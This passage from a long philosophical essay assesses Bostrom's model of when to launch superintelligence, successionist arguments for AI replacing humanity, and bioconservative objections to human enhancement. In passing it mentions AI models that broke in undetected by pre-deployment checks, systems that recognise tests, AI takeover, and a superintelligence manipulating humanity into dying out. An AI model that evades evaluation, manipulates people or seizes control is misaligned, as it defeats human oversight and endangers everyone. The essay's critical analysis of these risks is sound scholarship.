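| Plus diminishing returns | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

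Bostrom concludes that the best delays tend to be modest. This is true of the first column, but when safety progress is slow, the best delay ranges from none to several decades, and nobody knows how fast safety is improving. People who share MIRI's estimate of a risk above 90% could accept his method and still want a long ban. At a starting risk of 95% and 1% progress, the basic formula gives a wait of 31 years (the paper's own table has 14.3, apparently an error), and discounting raises this to 93 years.

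The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. In the model, one person in forty dies each year, which would mean some 200 million deaths a year. The real number is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day, because most people now alive are not yet old. That is 0.8% of the population. With this rate in the formula, the acceptable risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% grows from nine years to about twenty. The right figures lie somewhere in between, since the present population would age during the wait and its death rate would rise.

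### Who can afford to wait?

People also differ from the average in how much risk they should accept. By the same formula, if risk falls 10% a year, someone who expects to live ten more years should accept a launch at a risk of 48%, while someone who expects to live sixty more should wait until the risk falls to 13%. The sick and the poor, like the old, have less to lose and often fewer years left. Bostrom points out that if society gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many moral theories recommend, the best launch date is earlier.

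One could object that people who have reached seventy have had a full life, so the young, who would lose most in a disaster, have the stronger claim. Accepting this would make the best delay considerably longer. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to prolong them. Bostrom answers that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, so concern for relatives may roughly cancel out.

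### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

So far the model has treated every year of safety work as equally useful. Bostrom expects the work to be most useful after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. His slogan compares fast development followed by slow deployment to a ship that sails quickly into the harbour and docks slowly.

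In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for the following year, and more slowly after that. If launching today carried a 20% risk of killing everyone, the best pause between building the system and launching it would be about nine months. If people could also choose how quickly to reach the capability, they would do best to have it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk when they launched would still be about 10%.

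The rapid progress at the end is an assumption, and the break-ins by Anthropic's models give some reason to doubt it. The company's checks on the finished models had given no warning of anything so severe. A system that recognises tests could make this stage less informative than Bostrom hopes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raises a difficulty about timing in his newsletter *Import AI 445*, where he writes that critics might compare a pause at the last moment to catching a falling knife.

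### The people the model leaves out

Bostrom takes a person-affecting stance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, restricting the analysis to people who already exist. On an impersonal view, it would also matter whether future generations ever come into being. He leaves that analysis for later, and says in a preface to the online version that he may never write it.

A small concession to future generations changes the result considerably. In the case with a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress a year, if people now alive gave up a tenth of their expected years for the sake of those who come later, they could wait about ten years longer, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. From an impersonal point of view, the delay is worthwhile. About 620 million people would die during those ten years at today's rate, but cutting the risk of extinction by 12 percentage points would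 save more than 10^15 lives in expectation, based on Bostrom's earlier estimate of 10^16 future lives. Even if humanity could expect only nine billion more lives, the cut would save about 1.1 billion. Bostrom had found in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely.

In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that even existing people want more than years of good health. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but that it might be one of several theories in a "moral parliament" and was worth working out on its own. He thought AI could help people understand the world better. He said the wish for the world to go on belonged in the analysis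 he had set aside. This is a fair defence of the paper as an exercise, but in making it he concedes that the paper's dates are not recommendations.

Another commenter called it deeply sociopathic to gamble with everyone's future for one's own survival, and asked what earlier generations would have done by the same reasoning. Suppose people with forty years left could have taken a gamble with a 5% chance of living 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction. The gamble would have raised their expected lifespan to 70 years, so by the simple rule they should have accepted it. If they had, almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born.

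A defender of the paper replied that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, as falling birth rates suggest. But a couple who decide against a third child still care whether other people's children live. The charge of sociopathy still goes too far, since many philosophers hold person-affecting views for reasons unrelated to selfishness. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* describes the objection long considered the most serious, which is that these views seem to permit creating a person with a barely good life when one could have created a different person with a wonderful life. Some philosophers now accept this implication, and others have devised versions of the views that avoid it.

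Bostrom says his probability can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A third commenter noticed that the simple rule would then favor killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% very long lives. Bostrom replied that the rule shows only when life expectancy rises and doesn't make such a risk acceptable. He added that going out and killing people may differ morally from letting technology progress. That distinction applies less well to a company that launches a system it knows may kill everyone, because launching the system is also an act.

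### Consent to the operation

The paper shocked the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had long admired Bostrom's work on existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions whenever somebody objects. He suspects that most people would think it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. He also complains that the paper favours an immediate launch in some cases where the risk is 95%. The basic model does favour this, but only where waiting makes the technology little or no safer.

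Häggström's main demand is consent, by which he means that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't require everyone's agreement, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom never mentions consent in the paper. In the comments, he had told the earlier critic that a surgeon's patient makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform that choice no matter who should make it. He expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he asks how people might nudge them.

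Bostrom's surgery comparison weakens his case. A patient can accept a dangerous operation for herself, but not on behalf of everyone else in the ward. Bostrom could answer that a ban also binds people who never agreed to it, including those who will die waiting for a cure. But their claim is weaker, because a right to refuse a risk is easier to defend than a right to a treatment that endangers everyone else. If superintelligence would threaten people who don't want it, those who want to launch it have the burden of persuading the others.

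The model also leaves out self-rule. Its basic version counts years of life, so the comfortable world described earlier, in which an AI makes all the important decisions, would count as a complete success. The quality weight could in principle reflect a loss of control, but Bostrom uses it only to rate life after launch as better. He has argued in *Deep Utopia* that such a life could keep its meaning. The model includes no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

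### What makes a pause worth its cost

Even with all these corrections, if superintelligence could cure the diseases that now kill people, some people would die during a pause who would otherwise have lived, and advocates of a ban should count them. How many depends on whether other medicine could save them. Bostrom gives an example in which age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting fifty years would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. For a transhumanist this is a large omission, since a treatment for ageing would prevent deaths from ageing without endangering humanity.

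Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse a later one they need. Work may move to less careful developers or to the military. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, making progress more explosive when it resumes. A short moratorium may also become a permanent ban. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause and work on safety, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he puts present leads at only a few months, shorter than many of the pauses in his tables.

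*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the harm from a pause differently. In its model, an extra month of research makes later development safer, but existing systems remain a danger while the laboratory waits. If those systems are dangerous enough, pausing at the wrong moment can do harm even when nobody is waiting for a cure. The calculation becomes harder if computing power grows during the pause, because the laboratory will then restart with more of it.

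Pausing late also has a security problem. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview with the alignment researcher, who sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal the system partway through, and the laboratories could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. On this argument, some of the pause has to come before the harbour. A pause with a stated end condition might also be less likely to become permanent, provided outsiders can check whether the laboratories have met it.

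## Would it matter if machines replaced humanity with something better?

When Bostrom compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery, he assumes that the patient wants to survive. Successionists, who would accept or welcome humanity's replacement by AI, could call the operation a success even if the patient died, as long as something better took its place. Their idea is more than 160 years old, and some of the reasoning behind it is hard to answer.

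### From a newspaper letter to a courtroom

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He wrote that the pocket watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", which would be free of envy, greed and guilt, and which people would look up to.

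Butler expected these successors to keep us as we keep horses and dogs, not to kill us. They would treat us kindly because they would need us to repair and reproduce them. He admitted that machines might one day reproduce without help, which would remove that reason for kindness. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, adding that if this was already impossible, our servitude had begun. He was at least half joking, but he saw that a person can believe the machines would be better than us and still want to fight them, which later successionists tend to pass over.

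Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, left out the call to arms. His book *Mind Children* appeared in 1988, and in its sequel *Robot*, quoted by AbeBooks, he wrote that machines that learn our skills and share our values "can be viewed as children of our minds". Parents usually want their children to outdo them. But the comparison assumes that the machines will share our values, which nobody knows how to guarantee. *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* also promised arrangements for a comfortable human life in a fully automated economy, so he imagined a future for people closer to retirement than to extermination.

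Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave Patel four reasons: no single government or organisation runs the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. The last reason is the weakest, because the physicists who built the atomic bomb were more intelligent than most of the politicians who took charge of it.

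Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, it could still be bad, as a person's own death can be. He accepts that it could turn out well or badly, but has a separate reason for welcoming it. In his account, dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets and planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds, which he considers one of the universe's four great stages. In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) recommended meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But coming later doesn't make a stage better. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, which is hard to reconcile with inevitability, since people who can't refuse a change haven't volunteered for it.

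The public knows Google co-founder Larry Page's views mainly through accounts of a quarrel with Elon Musk. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk feared that machines would make people irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why consciousness would be less valuable in a machine, and accused Musk of bias in favour of his own species. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk, testifying against OpenAI in April 2026, dated the conversation to 2015 and said OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist".

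Musk had an interest in making Page look reckless, and the versions differ in substance as well as date. In Isaacson's account, Page makes an argument about value that depends on the machines being conscious. In the testimony quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Page makes no such argument and says it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans as long as AI survived.

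Musk has sounded resigned. In 2014 he hoped that humanity was not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and in 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared to be. (A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main system at startup and then has no further role.) Ginevra Davis, in *The Silicon Man*, published in Arena Magazine in March 2026, finds awe as well as defeat in the phrase. She points out that people prepare the way for others all the time, as immigrants did when they came to Ellis Island. But those immigrants chose to come, and they knew roughly what sort of beings their grandchildren would be.

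Davis also argues that probably nothing people do can ensure that superintelligence goes well for them, since by definition it will act in ways they can't conceive of. This argument goes too far, because people can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will try to win even though nobody can predict its moves. If people knew a superintelligence's goals, they could likewise say something about the result without foreseeing the steps.

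### The argument for replacement

Stripped of its cosmic history, the case for succession is short.

1. What makes a future valuable is the minds in it and what they experience, whatever species they belong to.
2. AI minds could have more of what is valuable, because there could be more of them or because each could have better experiences.
3. So a future in which AI replaced humanity could be better than one in which humanity continued.

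*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, discusses the "super-beneficiary", an idea from the philosophers Carl Shulman and Bostrom. It is a digital mind that would get far more well-being out of the same resources than a human does. Philosophers used to call such a creature a utility monster, and imagined it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being. A utilitarian seems obliged to give the monster everything and leave nothing for anyone else. Software that can be happy, if it is possible at all, could be copied millions of times.

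The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only that replacement *could* be better, and it compares two futures while leaving out how the world gets from one to the other. Anyone who wants to build the successors also has to show that the AI likely to be built would have such minds, and that people are entitled to bring the better future about.

### Would anybody be there?

*Unpicking Extinction* cites a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) in which Bostrom warns of a future society full of advanced technology and complex structures but without "any type of being that is conscious". He considers such a future worthless, and a successionist who believes that value lies in experience has to agree.

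Effective accelerationists, who want technology to advance as fast as possible, reply that unconscious intelligence would lose out in evolution to the conscious kind. They offer little support for this, and there is some evidence against it. Chess programs beat every human player, presumably without experiencing anything, although chess is a narrow task. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), allows that anything clever enough to outcompete us may have to be conscious, but also considers the unlucky possibility that consciousness accompanies only a tiny part of useful information processing. He also worries that a society of AIs might be more like a single hive mind than a nation of individuals, and that it might have no music or art, if those come from quirks of the human brain and the human wish to impress.

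Uncertainty about whether AI successors would be conscious changes the comparison more than successionists tend to admit. Someone who gives them a 50% chance of being conscious should prefer them only if a future of conscious successors would be worth more than twice as much as a human one. A successionist can answer that it might be worth a trillion times as much, but then even a tiny chance of consciousness would justify replacing humanity. That argument multiplies a small probability by a vast value, which is also what makes Bostrom's larger sums suspect.

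An impartial successionist should also be willing to wait a century to find out which machines are conscious. If the future lasts a billion years, the delay would take up one ten-millionth of it, while replacing humanity with unconscious machines could not be undone.

### What would a misaligned AI leave behind?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks the usual case for delaying AI relies on an unstated preference for the human species. The case is that extinction would mean losing an enormous future. Barnett accepts this reasoning for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind. But he argues that an AI that took over could build a civilisation across the galaxy, so that future would still happen, with AIs instead of people. He compares the change to one generation giving way to the next.

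Barnett agrees that human extinction would be a disaster for everyone who died. But that is a concern about people now alive, who also stand to gain from the medicine AI could provide. He thinks that anyone who puts the risk of extinction fairly low, say below 15%, would personally do better if AI arrived sooner.

Barnett is right that the end of humanity differs from the end of all value, and that people often confuse the two. It doesn't follow that those who fear misaligned AI are attached to human biology. Yudkowsky, for one, has said that his view doesn't depend on preserving biological humans. He expects that nearly any AI people might build would fill the universe with things of no value to anyone. The standard illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have no reason to create happy minds, or to avoid creating miserable ones that helped it make paperclips.

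When critics put a version of this to Barnett, he answered that we should suspend judgment, because nobody knows what an AI civilisation would be like and it could be much better or much worse than ours. But we do know that human beings have experiences and that some human lives go well, and we don't know either of these things about AI. A system trained on human writing might pick up some concern for others, which is a reason to doubt that it would be as empty as the paperclip maker, but hardly a reason to be indifferent about who inherits the universe. A successionist who wants flourishing machines therefore needs alignment as much as Musk does, because an AI with arbitrary goals would neglect the welfare of machines as well as people.

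The comparison with generations has a similar weakness. When Sutton suggested to Patel that people could choose to regard AIs as their offspring, Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too. The family connection would not reassure parents who learned that their children would grow up to be Nazis. They would care about the children's values and try to influence them beforehand.

### Taking humanity's side

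The objections so far start from the premise that species doesn't matter in itself. The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected this premise in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. Sutton asks people to step aside from being human and take the point of view of the universe, but Williams thought there was no such point of view. There is therefore no cosmic ranking that places human beings either above other creatures or level with them. People who help someone because she is a human being are acting on a loyalty, much as they do when they help a relative, and are not making a mistake about her cosmic importance.

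Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to Earth, study us carefully and conclude that things would go better without us. He thought the question left for human beings would be which side to be on, and that anyone who kept asking whether the aliens had calculated correctly would have missed the point.

Alexander tells a cruder story, in which an alien fleet is coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would fight for the humans, and notes that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. But he appeals to rights to life, liberty and property to explain the case, and these would give anyone a reason to resist a murderer of any species. A story that tested loyalty to humankind would have aliens who hurt nobody and move in after the last human has died peacefully. Many people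 would still feel that something had been lost, though perhaps fewer than would fight the fleet.

Hendrycks wants to turn partiality into a theory. He calls it eigenism, and it tells each person to weight the well-being of others by how closely connected they are. In symbols, if w is someone's well-being and c the strength of the connection, a simple version of the contrast is

impartial total = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …

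eigenist total = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

A parent may then care more about her own child than about a stranger, and still care about the stranger. Hendrycks says this lets people show moral consideration for AIs without letting AIs replace humanity.

In this simple form, however, the weights would still let a large enough number of AIs outweigh humanity. Suppose a typical AI mind counts for a thousandth as much as a typical human being. Eight trillion equally happy AI minds would then match the eight billion people now alive. Bostrom's estimates of the number of minds on computers are vastly larger. An eigenist could set the weight of AIs at zero or cap their total weight, but would have to justify this. Moravec would also say that machines formed by human culture are closely connected to us, in which case their weight should be high.

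Critics also object that people tend to feel closer to those of their own race, sex or nation, so a theory built on connection seems to approve of old prejudices. One critic reads the paper that sets out eigenism as giving the family dog about three quarters of the weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in arguments about AI and seeing how they sound. Hendrycks also relies heavily on the fact that most people find the utilitarian conclusion appalling, but slave owners would have found impartiality appalling too.

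Williams had a partial answer. Racists rarely treat skin colour as a reason in itself. They falsely claim that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous, whereas a preference for human beings doesn't need any false claim about machines. This distinguishes it from most actual racism, but not from the racism of someone who prefers his own group and gives no reason. To exclude that too, we need to limit partiality, so that people may favour their own group when they give help but may not violate anyone's rights. If AIs are conscious, the same limit would protect them. Sutton has drawn a similar conclusion. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports him as arguing that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. That is a reason to treat them decently or not to build them, but not a reason to let them replace humanity.

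### Do utilitarians want people dead?

Hendrycks calls utilitarians in AI companies an insider threat. His numbers come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that roughly 10% of people working in the field would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than us, and another 5% or so because they expect it to be fitter for survival. These figures are Critch's impressions, not survey results. Hendrycks counts the 10% as evidence of utilitarian thinking, though a person can believe AI will be morally superior without believing morality is about maximising well-being. Much of his remaining evidence consists of friendships, marriages and careers that link company staff to effective altruism, a movement sympathetic to utilitarian ideas. He concedes that possibly none of these people would endorse extinction.

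A utilitarian has ordinary reasons to oppose killing eight billion people, beginning with the suffering and the lost years of life. Sharing resources with people would also require little sacrifice. Hendrycks describes a compromise from Shulman and Bostrom's paper in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and people keep 0.01%. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium.

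His better point is that nobody can control the outcome so precisely. A strict utilitarian might well choose a gamble on a vastly larger number of happy AIs over certain human survival. Once the AIs held nearly everything, people would keep their share only as long as the AIs chose to honour the arrangement.

### Dying out and being gone

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres examined what would be bad about a superintelligence killing everyone. Torres separates going extinct, the process in which people die out, from being extinct, the state of affairs afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that a process involving suffering or unwanted early death would be bad, but people disagree about the rest. On *equivalence views*, only the process can be bad, because afterwards nobody would be left to miss anything. On *further-loss views*, the absence of later people, discoveries or art is also bad, possibly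 much worse than the deaths. *Pro-extinctionists* think the world would be better without us, but most of them condemn killing people to bring that about.

The table applies these views to two of Torres's cases and to the one that successionists care about.

| View | Everyone freely stops having children | AI kills everyone and leaves nothing of value | AI kills everyone and then flourishes |
|---|---|---|---|
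| Equivalence | Not bad | Very bad, because of the suffering and deaths | Just as bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad | Even worse | The deaths are very bad; the further loss depends on what the AI carries on |
| Pro-extinctionist | An improvement | The killing is very bad, the result an improvement | Depends on whether the AI suffers or does damage in its turn |

Torres, who leans towards the equivalence view, adds that the process could be worse than any ordinary catastrophe because people could no longer comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

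Nothing in the table would justify killing humanity. Even if a future full of happy machines would be better than ours, nobody would be entitled to murder the present population to bring it about, just as a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five with the organs. Successionists who accept this can still think it doesn't much matter whether our species survives once posthumans arrive. Torres, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), calls this view "extinction neutralism" and, as part of a broader criticism of Silicon Valley's ideologies, says it is widespread there.

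The hardest case for opponents of succession is therefore a peaceful one, in which people gradually stop having children and conscious, decent machines carry on. Equivalence theorists would not object, and Sutton would have the voluntary change he asks for. Torres considers a version in which a superintelligence persuades everybody to remain childless, and thinks equivalence theorists would accept it if the arguments were genuinely good and nobody was coerced. But people who reason much less well than the machine could hardly tell a good argument from expert manipulation, so they might never know whether dying out had been their own choice.

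## Does altering or surpassing human nature take away human dignity?

Successionists imagine a world without human beings. Most transhumanists would rather alter people than replace them, but some critics find this almost as disturbing because they believe it would take away human dignity.

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant distinguished between having a price and having dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by something else of equal worth, but a person has dignity and cannot be replaced. If a shop breaks your watch, it can make up for the loss with a new one, but if a hospital kills your brother, no other person can make up for his death, even one with better qualities. Kant concluded that we must never treat people merely as a means to our own ends.

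Dignity in this sense is moral standing, which does not depend on rank. Kant based it on the capacity to act for moral reasons and attributed it to all rational beings, human or not. He thought mistreatment violates a person's dignity without abolishing it. On this view, an alteration could remove dignity only by destroying someone's capacity for morality, and a better memory or a longer life would not do that. Bioconservatives therefore need either a different account of dignity or an argument that altering people violates it.

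### Disgust as a warning

In 1997 scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult ewe. Many people recoiled from the idea of cloning a human being but couldn't say why, and the American bioethicist Leon Kass thought they didn't have to. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people have got over some old revulsions. In crucial cases, though, he thinks it expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. Incest between father and daughter, for example, horrifies people even when both consent, and the genetic risks alone don't seem to explain what is wrong with it. Kass infers that widespread horror is evidence of a violation, and that anyone who dismisses the horror as superstition has to prove that it is.

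Kass does explain some of his horror at cloning. He thinks it damages our nature as embodied, sexual beings, and the family relations that rest on it. Ordinary children are equally related to both parents, who are surprised by what they turn out to be like. A clone would be the twin of her parent, who had already lived with the same genes, and she would exist because somebody planned her. Kass calls this making children instead of begetting them, and considers it a form of despotism even when the cloners mean well.

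The incest example shows that people can be right to be horrified without having an argument ready, but it doesn't help us tell this horror from the horror many white Americans once felt at marriages between black and white people. Kass could say that revulsion at cloning is much more widespread, but widespread feelings can also mislead. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) notes that in the 1970s people predicted severe psychological damage to children who learned that they came from a test tube, and that this prediction proved entirely false. Kass still calls it inherently dehumanising to separate procreation from sex, love and intimacy, "no matter how good the product". That standard counts at least partly against in vitro fertilisation, which has produced millions of people who seem no less human than anyone else. Disgust is a good reason to stop and look for an argument,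 but it carries less weight if a long search finds none.

### What equality rests on

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worries that altering human nature could undermine equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that all human beings share an essential quality, which he calls Factor X, that entitles them to a higher moral status than the rest of nature. According to The Christian Century, Factor X consists of reason, moral choice, language and a broad range of emotions. Fukuyama thinks liberal democracies can justify giving people equal rights despite their differences in wealth and talent only if people have something more important in common. If biotechnology altered that common nature, enhanced people might claim greater rights, and infants, disabled people or the unenhanced might lose the standing they have now.

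Tobey criticises Fukuyama's Factor X as circular and incomplete in *What's Really Wrong with Genetic Enhancement*. Such a charge could arise because newborns cannot speak or make moral choices, and some people never will. If they have equal standing because they belong to a species whose members usually can, Fukuyama still has to explain why species membership matters so much. If the capacities themselves matter, a posthuman who reasons, speaks and feels also has Factor X.

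Fukuyama could still be right about the politics, since enhanced people might believe they deserved more even if they didn't. Bostrom answers that Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to non-white people without taking it away from anyone else. He adds that the tallest nine tenths of the population could band together and enslave the shortest tenth, but laws and institutions prevent this. The comparison works for modest enhancements, but greatly enhanced people, unlike tall people, might be better than others at outwitting courts and parliaments. For beings capable of taking over the planet, Fukuyama's worry about equality becomes a version of the alignment problem, and Bostrom accepts that their creators would have to ensure they had humane inclinations.

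### Being someone else's project

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2003) is concerned with the relationship between designers and the people they design. In *The Future of Human Nature*, he compares ordinary upbringing with genetic selection. If ambitious parents push their daughter towards the violin, she can argue with them, and years later she can still reject their reasons and free herself from their influence. If they chose her genes for musical talent, their intention has already shaped her body, and she never had a chance to respond to it.

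Habermas thinks this could damage her sense of being the author of her own life. It could also damage the equality between generations, because her parents would have made a decision about her that she could never make about them. He draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who linked the human capacity to begin something new, which she called "natality", to birth. He suggests that people may be able to see themselves as free to make a new beginning only if no other person controlled their own. He also wonders whether a designed person might simply respond, "so what?"

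Habermas makes an exception for medicine. A doctor who prevents a serious disease may assume that the future person would agree to the treatment, and so can regard the embryo as a patient instead of a thing to manufacture. He even considers strengthening the immune system and prolonging life compatible with this medical attitude. That leaves room for one of the main transhumanist aims, since a treatment for ageing would prolong life without committing anyone to a particular pursuit, such as playing the violin.

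*Metapsychology*'s review of Habermas's *The Future of Human Nature* objects that he writes of genetic programming although the genome is not a program, only one of many resources that shape an organism. But Habermas says explicitly that his worry does not depend on genes determining what people become. A girl whose parents had her genes altered to make her a violinist could resent their plan even if she played badly. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, also defends him, arguing that such critics misread him as making a claim about empirical conditions and about means and ends.

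Bostrom's better objection is that a child has no more choice over her genes when chance determines them than when her parents do. Good health, intelligence and self-control would probably open up more lives to her than they closed off. According to Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, Habermas accepts that his argument would fail if an alteration increased a person's choices. This concession leaves him with a good case against designing a child for one particular career, but a much weaker one against improving her general abilities.

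His contrast with upbringing is also less sharp than it looks. A child cannot change her first language by arguing with her parents, and a child genetically designed to be a violinist can still ask her parents for their reasons, tell them they were wrong and choose another pursuit. Jonas feared that genetic planning would lead to "the future bondage of the living to the dead". Bostrom replies that later generations would have the technology to undo whatever they disliked. But they would also have to want to undo it, and parents or governments who made children docile might remove the wish to object. Kant and Habermas would both have strong grounds for condemning that.

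### Gifts, some of them poisoned

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the American philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) objects to designer children because their designers want to master everything and lose the sense that human talents are partly a gift. He doesn't think autonomy explains what is wrong, since nobody chooses their own genes anyway, and a child's autonomy cannot explain our unease about adults who enhance themselves. He also rejects unfairness as an explanation, because some athletes have always had better genes than others.

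According to Sandel, genetic enhancement would change three things. Parents would lose a lesson in humility, because having a child whose traits they did not choose teaches them what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". People would also bear a daunting amount of responsibility. A coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame him for being too short. Finally, solidarity would weaken. People pool their risks in health insurance partly because they don't know who will fall ill, and one reason for successful people to share their wealth is that they did nothing to deserve their talents.

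The point about responsibility is convincing, because where prenatal tests are routine, the parents of a disabled child may already have to explain why they did not use them. The point about solidarity is weaker. A girl whose parents bought her a talent for mathematics has done no more to earn it than a girl who got it by chance, so she has just as much reason to share what it brings her. Sandel could reply that people who inherit advantages often persuade themselves that they deserve them. He would then be predicting how enhanced people would feel, and there are too few of them to test the prediction.

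Kass also speaks of human nature as a gift, but Bostrom replies that some of nature's gifts are poisoned. They include cancer, malaria and dementia, and our own nature makes us prone to murder, rape, torture and racism. Had nature been a real parent, he writes, "she would have been in jail for child abuse and murder". Nobody would choose these things, so the fact that a trait is natural can't be enough reason to keep it.

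Fukuyama answers that our good characteristics are closely connected to bad ones such as violence and aggression. A person who could not feel anger might also be unmoved by injustice. This may well be true of many traits, but it is mainly a reason to be careful, just as evolutionary balance can be a reason to leave a trait alone under the reversal test. It doesn't show that someone who became less cruel without becoming indifferent would lose any dignity.

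Sandel can accept most of this, because he does not defend every natural trait. He thinks medicine honours nature by letting a child's capacities flourish, and he criticises parents who push their children with tutors and tennis camps as well as those who might use genes. He objects to a one-sided attitude, so his argument cannot settle whether any particular enhancement is wrong. A couple might choose one gene for their child out of love and still accept her as she turned out.

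### Could a posthuman have dignity?

Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral standing from dignity as excellence, the quality people mean when they say someone bore a misfortune with dignity. He argues that posthumans could have both. Our cities, telephones and long lives might already make us look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, but they have not taken away our moral standing.

Kass expects the opposite. In a passage Bostrom quotes, he predicts that people who master their own nature will end up like the inhabitants of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, pacified by drugs and without deep loves or longings. Man, he says, will become a "contented cow". Bostrom replies that Huxley's characters are not posthuman. Their rulers deliberately stunt their minds and condition them not to want independence, whereas transhumanists want to increase people's abilities and let them decide for themselves.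 This is a fair reading of the novel, but people free to choose might still gradually choose that kind of contentment, and defending individual choice does little to prevent this danger.

Dignity as excellence is harder to assess than dignity as standing. Bostrom (2008), in *Dignity and Enhancement*, treats excellence as something that comes in degrees and that technology might increase. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* says he ignores the warnings against a posthuman world in the work of the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who described dignity as people experience it. We admire a woman who stays calm when a stranger insults her because she has learned to control her temper. We might admire her less if an implant made anger impossible. But we also admire people who are calm by nature, though they did nothing to earn it. An enhancement that gave her more control but left her free to lose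 her temper would be easier to reconcile with dignity than one that took away that choice.

### The pope's defence of limits

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) dated 15 May, Pope Leo XIV (2026) takes up this dispute in the context of AI. He calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance", but criticizes the "technocratic paradigm", a phrase his predecessor Francis used for the habit of treating the world as material to control. Leo applies the phrase to digital power. He also examines transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives that underlie the development of technology.

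Leo XIV also counts "the limit" among the things that must not be lost, along with the heart and the grandeur of the human person. A defender of limits can argue that compassion grows out of them, and it is hard to imagine compassion among beings who never needed anything from one another. A second argument is that treating human beings as something to surpass makes some lives look less worthy. This would harm people who never receive an enhancement, and it could begin long before anyone knew how to make a posthuman.

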